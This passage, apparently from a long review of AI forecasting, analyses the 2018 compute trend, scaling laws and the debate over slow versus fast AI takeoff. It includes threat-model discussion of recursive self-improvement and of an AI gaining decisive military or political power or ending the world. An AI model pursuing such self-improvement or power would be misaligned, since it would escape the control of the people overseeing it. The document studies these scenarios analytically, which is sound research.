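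After about 1973, few experts treated HLMI as a medium-term possibility, and the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly for narrow commercial programs. Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one false alarm, which might well have fooled him, but that this was too few to count heavily against his estimate. But if experts rarely said after 1973 that human-level AI was close, they had few chances to be wrong again, and they were wrong the one time that many leading researchers did say so. A single case is weak evidence, but it supports the critics more than Karnofsky allowed.

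### The compute trend

Karnofsky had lacked a good trend to extrapolate, and in May 2018 OpenAI published a possible one. *AI and compute* (2018), which Amodei, by then at OpenAI, wrote with Danny Hernandez, estimated training compute for well-known systems that had used a lot of it for their time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is $10^{15}$ operations a second for one day, or about $10^{20}$ operations.

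Amodei and Hernandez used two methods. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they started from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed they assumed the chips reached in practice, usually a third. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips:

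$$2 \times 0.00158\ \text{petaflop/s} \times 5.5\ \text{days} \times 0.33 \approx 0.0057\ \text{petaflop/s-days}$$

OpenAI rounded at an earlier step and reported 0.0058. Counting operations directly gave a similar figure, 0.0054. Other estimates needed more guesswork. For Google's translation system, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the hardware figure by about 32 because the production version had trained on far more data.

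The largest system was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives its training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. The increase from AlexNet is therefore

$$\frac{1860}{0.0058} \approx 320{,}000 \approx 2^{18.3}$$

Training compute doubled 18.3 times in the about 61 months between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, or once every 3.3 months. OpenAI fitted a line through all its systems and got 3.4 months. The original post said 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough here, because an error of a factor of three in the compute ratio between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would change the number of doublings by only 1.6.

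Chips had not improved nearly that fast. At the rate of Moore's Law, the observation that computing power per chip doubles about every two years, the increase over the period would have been sevenfold. Most of the growth came from developers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and called for work on safety in case capabilities rose quickly. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years.

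### How long could it last, and what did it mean?

Ryan Carey worked out when the trend would become unaffordable, in a guest post for AI Impacts in July 2018:

- With a doubling every 3.5 months, the compute in the largest experiments grew tenfold about every 0.97 years.
- The price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on the period measured.
- By Carey's calculation, the cost of the largest experiment therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
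- AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.
- The US government might spend at most $200 billion on one experiment, or 1 percent of national output, roughly what it had devoted to the Manhattan Project.
- Going from $10 million to $200 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or 4.3 tenfold steps, which would take 5 to 6 years.

In the third step, Carey mistakenly treated 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years per increase. Correcting this brings the government's limit forward to between 4.5 and 5.5 years, which hardly affects the argument. A technology company able to spend $20 billion would reach its limit sooner, after about 3.5 to 4.5 years by Carey's figures. If new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last 3 to 4 years longer. These cases gave Carey's range of 3.5 to 10 years.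 He stressed that these figures were upper limits and that the trend might end earlier.

Carey also calculated when the trend would reach the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. A middling estimate of that compute is 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. An AI with that much compute might match an adult, but only if its learning algorithm were as efficient as the brain's. The lowest estimate was about 200 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had already been trained with more than that, and it could only play Go.

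In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether fast growth in compute was a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if that improvement had taken far more compute than they thought, each doubling of compute had produced less progress than they thought. Suppose someone had assumed that compute grew sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings, and then learned that it had doubled 18 times. If compute was the main source of progress, each doubling had produced less than a sixth of the improvement they had credited to it. Garfinkel added that faster growth also becomes unaffordable sooner. He noted that people usually read such figures pessimistically in other fields. For example, when drug companies spend exponentially more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate, people don't usually take the spending as a sign of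 imminent breakthroughs.

Garfinkel allowed that faster growth in compute would bring human-level AI closer if such AI needs some fixed amount of compute and little else. But someone would have to estimate that amount, show that developers could reach it before the money ran out, and show that compute was nearly all they lacked. He doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly.

### What happened to the trend

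The trend stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Growth then resumed more slowly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. This is about a fivefold increase each year, compared with more than elevenfold under the 2018 trend.

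Brockman's five-year period ended in mid-2023. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. That was 130 times as many as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied an increase of more than 500,000 times.

By July 2025 the gap was wider still. xAI's Grok 4, released that month, was the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. AlphaGo Zero had used $1.6 \times 10^{23}$, and 93 months had passed, enough for 27.4 doublings at the 2018 rate:

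$$1.6 \times 10^{23} \times 2^{27.4} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{31}$$

Grok 4's training compute fell short of this by a factor of about 55,000. The estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain, and AlphaGo Zero may have used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, but even with a starting point ten times lower, the shortfall would be a factor of more than 5,000. Training compute doubled about every eight months between the two systems.

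Carey was right that the trend could not last, but developers never came near his limits. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, a fortieth of what he thought a large company might spend. At the same price per operation, a model on the 2018 trend would have cost about $27 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, calculated that the cost of a model on that trend would pass US output in June 2026 if computing got no cheaper.

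Grok 4's training compute, about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, is also close to Carey's figure for simulating a brain through childhood. The trend would have reached that figure around the end of 2021.

Garfinkel's pessimistic reading was right that the growth in compute was unsustainable, but wrong about progress. That growth slowed sharply, and AI still went from mastering Go to proving famous open conjectures. Better methods account for part of this. CSET cites a finding that by 2018 developers could match AlexNet with a twenty-fifth of the compute used in 2012. More recently, the size of the largest training run has become a poor guide to which model is best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a flagship model whose final training run was smaller than its predecessor's. A post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as saying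 that its frontier models had for the most part used no more than $10^{26}$ operations, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

### From compute to performance

Even if the 2018 trend had continued, nobody could have used it alone to predict what AI would be able to do. OpenAI had measured how much compute went into training and observed that more compute tended to improve results, but had not measured how much it improved them.

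Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, supplied that relation for language models in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute $C$, the loss $L$ followed a simple curve:

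$$L(C) \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C_0$ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. A 300,000-fold increase, like the one from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, would cut it nearly in half. The returns to each extra operation shrink, as Garfinkel's argument would suggest, but they shrink predictably, so a developer could estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it.

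Planners could also use OpenAI's equations to estimate costs. CSET used them to calculate that a language model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and cost about $200 million. The equations predict how well such a model would guess the next word, but not whether it could do a scientist's job, so Karnofsky could not derive a date for transformative AI from them.

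## Whether advanced AI would arrive gradually or suddenly

How much warning people would have depends on how quickly AI advances as well as when it reaches human level. Governments and companies might adapt if AI transformed the economy over ten years, but not if it went from minor commercial uses to far beyond human ability in a week. Forecasters call this transition takeoff, and they disagreed about how long it would last and how to measure it.

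### Defining slow and fast

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The speed depends on two quantities:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is optimization power, the skilled effort put into improving the system, and $R$ is recalcitrance, or how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expected effort to grow as AI neared human level, because success would attract investment, and to grow faster still after a "crossover", when most of the effort came from the AI itself. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter, Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

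Recalcitrance matters most after the crossover. Suppose effort is then proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains the same amount each year, and there is no intelligence explosion. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. Nobody knew how to measure recalcitrance, so forecasters could not use the formula to determine which case to expect.

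Paul Christiano, who had helped start AI Impacts, proposed a testable definition in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes average growth of $2^{1/4}-1$, or about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. At its current growth rate of roughly 3 percent a year, world output doubles in about 23 years.

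Even a slow takeoff would therefore be abrupt by ordinary standards. If annual growth rose from 3 percent to 10, 15, 25 and 40 percent in successive years, and then to 100 percent, the takeoff would count as slow because output would multiply by 2.2 over the first four of those years. Yet the world would have gone from normal growth to annual doubling in five years. Bostrom would have called this takeoff moderate. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's argument, describes his scenario as much faster than any mainstream view and suggests classing it as a fast takeoff too.

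Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner. If AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040, a slow takeoff means that weaker AI transforms the economy during the 2030s, while a fast one leaves the economy looking normal until shortly before 2040. Yudkowsky, who expected a fast takeoff, objected that people who expect a slow one usually also expect the most powerful AI to arrive later. Christiano's claim is correct for a given arrival date, but the definition of a slow takeoff doesn't specify one.

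### Christiano's argument

Christiano expected AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50 percent a year to come before AI that could raise it to 100 percent, with a gap of years between them. His reasoning needs three premises, although he stated only two of them as the core of the argument:

- Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to build.
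- The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power.
- The worse version will come early enough, and spread quickly enough, for its effects to appear in world output years before the better one exists.

Yudkowsky, replying to the essay in 2021, argued that a small improvement in a technology can make a large difference to its effects. He accepted, as most people would, that worse versions come first. He granted that an almost-working nuclear reactor preceded the first working one by about an hour, but it produced hardly any power. He could think of no company that had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas before Amazon did and reached a tenth of its value, and no forerunner of Bitcoin that handled a tenth of its transactions.

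Christiano's best defence of the second premise is that if some sum of money would buy an AI able to take over the world, half that sum would probably have bought a very profitable AI six months earlier, and somebody would have spent it. AI Impacts made a similar point about guns. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump but the guns' value for money would not. This is a good reason to expect gradual economic effects only when investors can see the opportunity coming, and it does not establish that the gap would last years.

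### Chimpanzees, feedback loops and generality

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff came from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans developed science and industry. If AI followed the same path, systems just short of human level would be nearly useless, and slightly better ones would transform the world.

He answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for scientific ability. It selected for individual survival and reproduction, without foresight, so a small change might greatly improve an ability that had not been selected for. AI developers try to make their systems useful all along, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

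*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this answer into two claims. It gives 50 percent confidence to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. Culture might have been of little use to chimpanzees until they could copy one another accurately. If each copy of a skill has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the first error comes on average at the tenth copy, and at 95 percent it comes at the twentieth. A small gain in general ability could therefore make culture much more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for it throughout.

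Developers can miss important ideas too. The field of AI dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such networks. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. Training could then neglect an ability, much as evolution did. Christiano's answer rebuts the claim that the chimpanzee case makes a jump the natural expectation, but it does not show that progress will be smooth.

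His answer on recursive self-improvement is weaker. An AI that improves its own design could use the improvement to design a still better version, and so on. Christiano replied that an AI mediocre at this would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops can behave very differently on either side of a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, let each neutron produce $k$ new ones on average. Starting from one neutron, the expected number after 10,000 generations is

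$$0.999^{10000}\approx 0.00005 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.001^{10000}\approx 22{,}000$$

so a difference of 0.2 percent in $k$ decides whether the reaction dies out. AI Impacts was not persuaded that AI would behave like this, because feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. But that is a reason to doubt an explosion, not a defence of Christiano's reply. He needed the mediocre self-improver to arrive years before the great one, and nothing in his reply rules out weeks.

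A third route to a fast takeoff is a threshold of generality, beyond which an AI could learn almost anything given enough time. Christiano argued that if generality is very useful, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found that plausible but asked what would happen when someone gave such a system a hundred times more compute.

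Language models have since partly tested this disagreement. In 2020, GPT-3 could attempt a very wide range of written tasks but did many of them badly, and developers have used far more compute over the six years since to improve its successors. AI systems therefore became general well before they became very powerful, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky, however, considered GPT-3's generality shallow and thought a deeper kind might still appear suddenly. The evidence favours Christiano unless that deeper kind exists and current models lack it.

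### Yudkowsky's case and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion concerned the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves and say which assumptions historical observations had refuted. For example, someone who expects no explosion should be able to explain why each gain in intelligence would make the next one harder to get, and by how much.

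Yudkowsky drew much of his evidence from human ancestors. Their brains grew over evolutionary time, which he interpreted as a sign that the reproductive benefit of additional brain size was increasing, presumably because better wiring made the extra tissue more useful. He warned against treating the growth as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size. Another possible explanation is that brains grew because people had to manage larger social groups. In that case, the growing benefit might come from competition between people and offer little evidence about how to design better minds.

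The economist Robin Hanson had debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden, enormous rise in one AI's abilities. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, which would stop any one project from getting far ahead.

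DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of self-play, without studying any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that this was evidence against Hanson's view. The program had become stronger than its predecessors with a simpler design and without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. Within about two years, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI needing to redesign itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

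Hanson replied that he had never denied rapid progress on narrow tasks, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and expected broad ability to require complicated combinations of many tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away and described innovation as mostly "lots of little things", with an occasional bigger one.

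AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence for a sudden takeoff because Go has exact rules and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. Language models were a better test of Hanson's view, most of which has held up badly. In 2017, a reader who found Hanson more convincing said that a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be a strong reason to reconsider. Something close to that has happened, as one general approach has produced systems that write, program and prove theorems. So far, though, Hanson has been right that no single company would leave the rest of the economy behind, and several have stayed near the front together.

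### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts investigated whether sudden progress is normal. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), published the day before Christiano's essay, reviews eleven arguments for expecting a jump around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth. It concludes that none is convincing but leaves the question open.

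One of the eleven arguments is that a developer could copy a finished AGI onto a vast number of computers almost at once. Other software can be copied in the same way. A new audio player can spread very quickly, for example, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. AI Impacts could not see how copying would cause a jump in ability, though it would amplify one that had already occurred.

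The project also collected historical cases and measured each discontinuity by how many extra years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. For example, if a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention took it to 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it reached 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke from a well-formed trend.

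AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and 32 percent of the trends contained at least one. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treated that share as a loose upper bound. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8 percent.

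*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) described the ten events, which range from an Egyptian pyramid to a superconductor. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic. Per unit of weight, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. By the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, they were already worth a huge effort to build, so there had been no earlier market for worse versions. However, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, which fits its argument about guns.

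The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, may be a closer parallel to AI. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not fly far enough to cross. The first one that did averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so steady improvement in speed and range led to a sudden drop in crossing times. AI could have a similar effect in a job that it did quickly and cheaply long before it was reliable enough to work alone.

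The 38 trends averaged about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years per trend. At that rate, one such measure has about a 2 percent chance of a discontinuity over 20 years. With 50 independent measures, the chance that at least one would jump is $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64 percent. A jump is therefore unlikely in any particular measure that matters, but can still be likely in at least one of the many measures someone might later point to.

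It is also poor evidence about a takeoff lasting a year or two. If a measure already doubles every year, a century of progress is a $2^{100}$-fold increase, so AI could transform the world without producing a large discontinuity. Self-improvement might also accelerate smoothly. AI Impacts acknowledged that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though the difference might not matter to people living through it.

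### Is world output the right measure?

Christiano's definition has a different problem. It relies on world output, which may respond slowly to AI or not reflect its power at all. Yudkowsky expected output to stay near its usual trend until AI suddenly ended the world. Regulation and slow adoption would hold back the economic effects of weaker systems. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little if testing and approval still take months. An AI could also gain decisive military or political power before it had much effect on production.

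Output can understate AI progress even when people adopt AI everywhere. Suppose AI cuts the cost of half the goods in a fixed basket to a tenth and leaves the other half unchanged. The basket now costs 55 percent as much, so the same resources buy about 1.8 times as many baskets. If the cost of the first half falls to a ten-thousandth instead, the same resources buy 2.0 times as many. An AI that is a thousand times better at cutting costs therefore raises measured output by only another 10 percent.

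AI Impacts looked for past doublings of world output that had no earlier doubling over a period four times as long. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 nearly qualified. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

Christiano's test still has some use despite these objections. He wanted to know whether weaker AI would transform the world before the most powerful AI arrived. Annual growth of 19 percent would be unmistakable evidence of such a transformation, but the absence of that growth is harder to interpret.

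### What the surveyed researchers expected

Respondents to the surveys of 2012–13 and 2016 estimated the chance that AI vastly better than humans would exist within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median estimate for two years was 10 percent in both surveys. For thirty years, it was 75 percent in the earlier survey and 50 percent in the later one.

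The fall from 75 to 50 percent may reflect differences between the surveys rather than a change in expert opinion, since the respondents were different and the 2016 survey used a stricter definition of HLMI. The typical respondent in 2016 gave a 50 percent chance that the step would take more than thirty years. That is slower than either Christiano or Yudkowsky expected, and Bostrom would have called it a slow takeoff. The respondents' forecasts also covered progress after HLMI, while Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would happen before AI became that capable.

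### Evidence since 2019

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed. They chose whether an AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score of 35 points out of 42 within the contest's time limits, so Yudkowsky won.

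Someone who had found the two men equally credible on this question should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one. This modest shift applies only partly to the question of takeoff, because both had thought gold unlikely and the bet concerned one kind of mathematics. A slightly weaker result had also given warning a year earlier. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they needed up to three days for some problems.

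AI has also begun to speed up AI research. *Lossy self-improvement* describes AI tools as abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs, but argues that this self-improvement is real without leading to a fast takeoff. AI that is mediocre at improving AI has therefore arrived before AI that is great at it, as Christiano predicted. His argument also requires years to pass between the two, which nobody can yet confirm.

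One reason to doubt a fast takeoff is that the tasks left to people would limit the overall speed of research. If agents did half of all research instantly while people did the other half at their old speed, research would go at most $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ times as fast. If agents did 90 percent of the work, the limit would be ten times, so this argument weakens as agents take over more of the work.

World output still grows at about 3 percent a year, so it has not doubled in four years, let alone one. AI has settled famous mathematical problems without visibly affecting that growth, a gap between ability and output of the kind Yudkowsky expected. This gap counts against Christiano's view only if extremely powerful AI is close, because he predicted faster growth in the years just before such AI, not at every earlier stage. If such AI arrives by the end of 2030, a slow takeoff would require growth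 to average at least 19 percent a year from the start of 2027.
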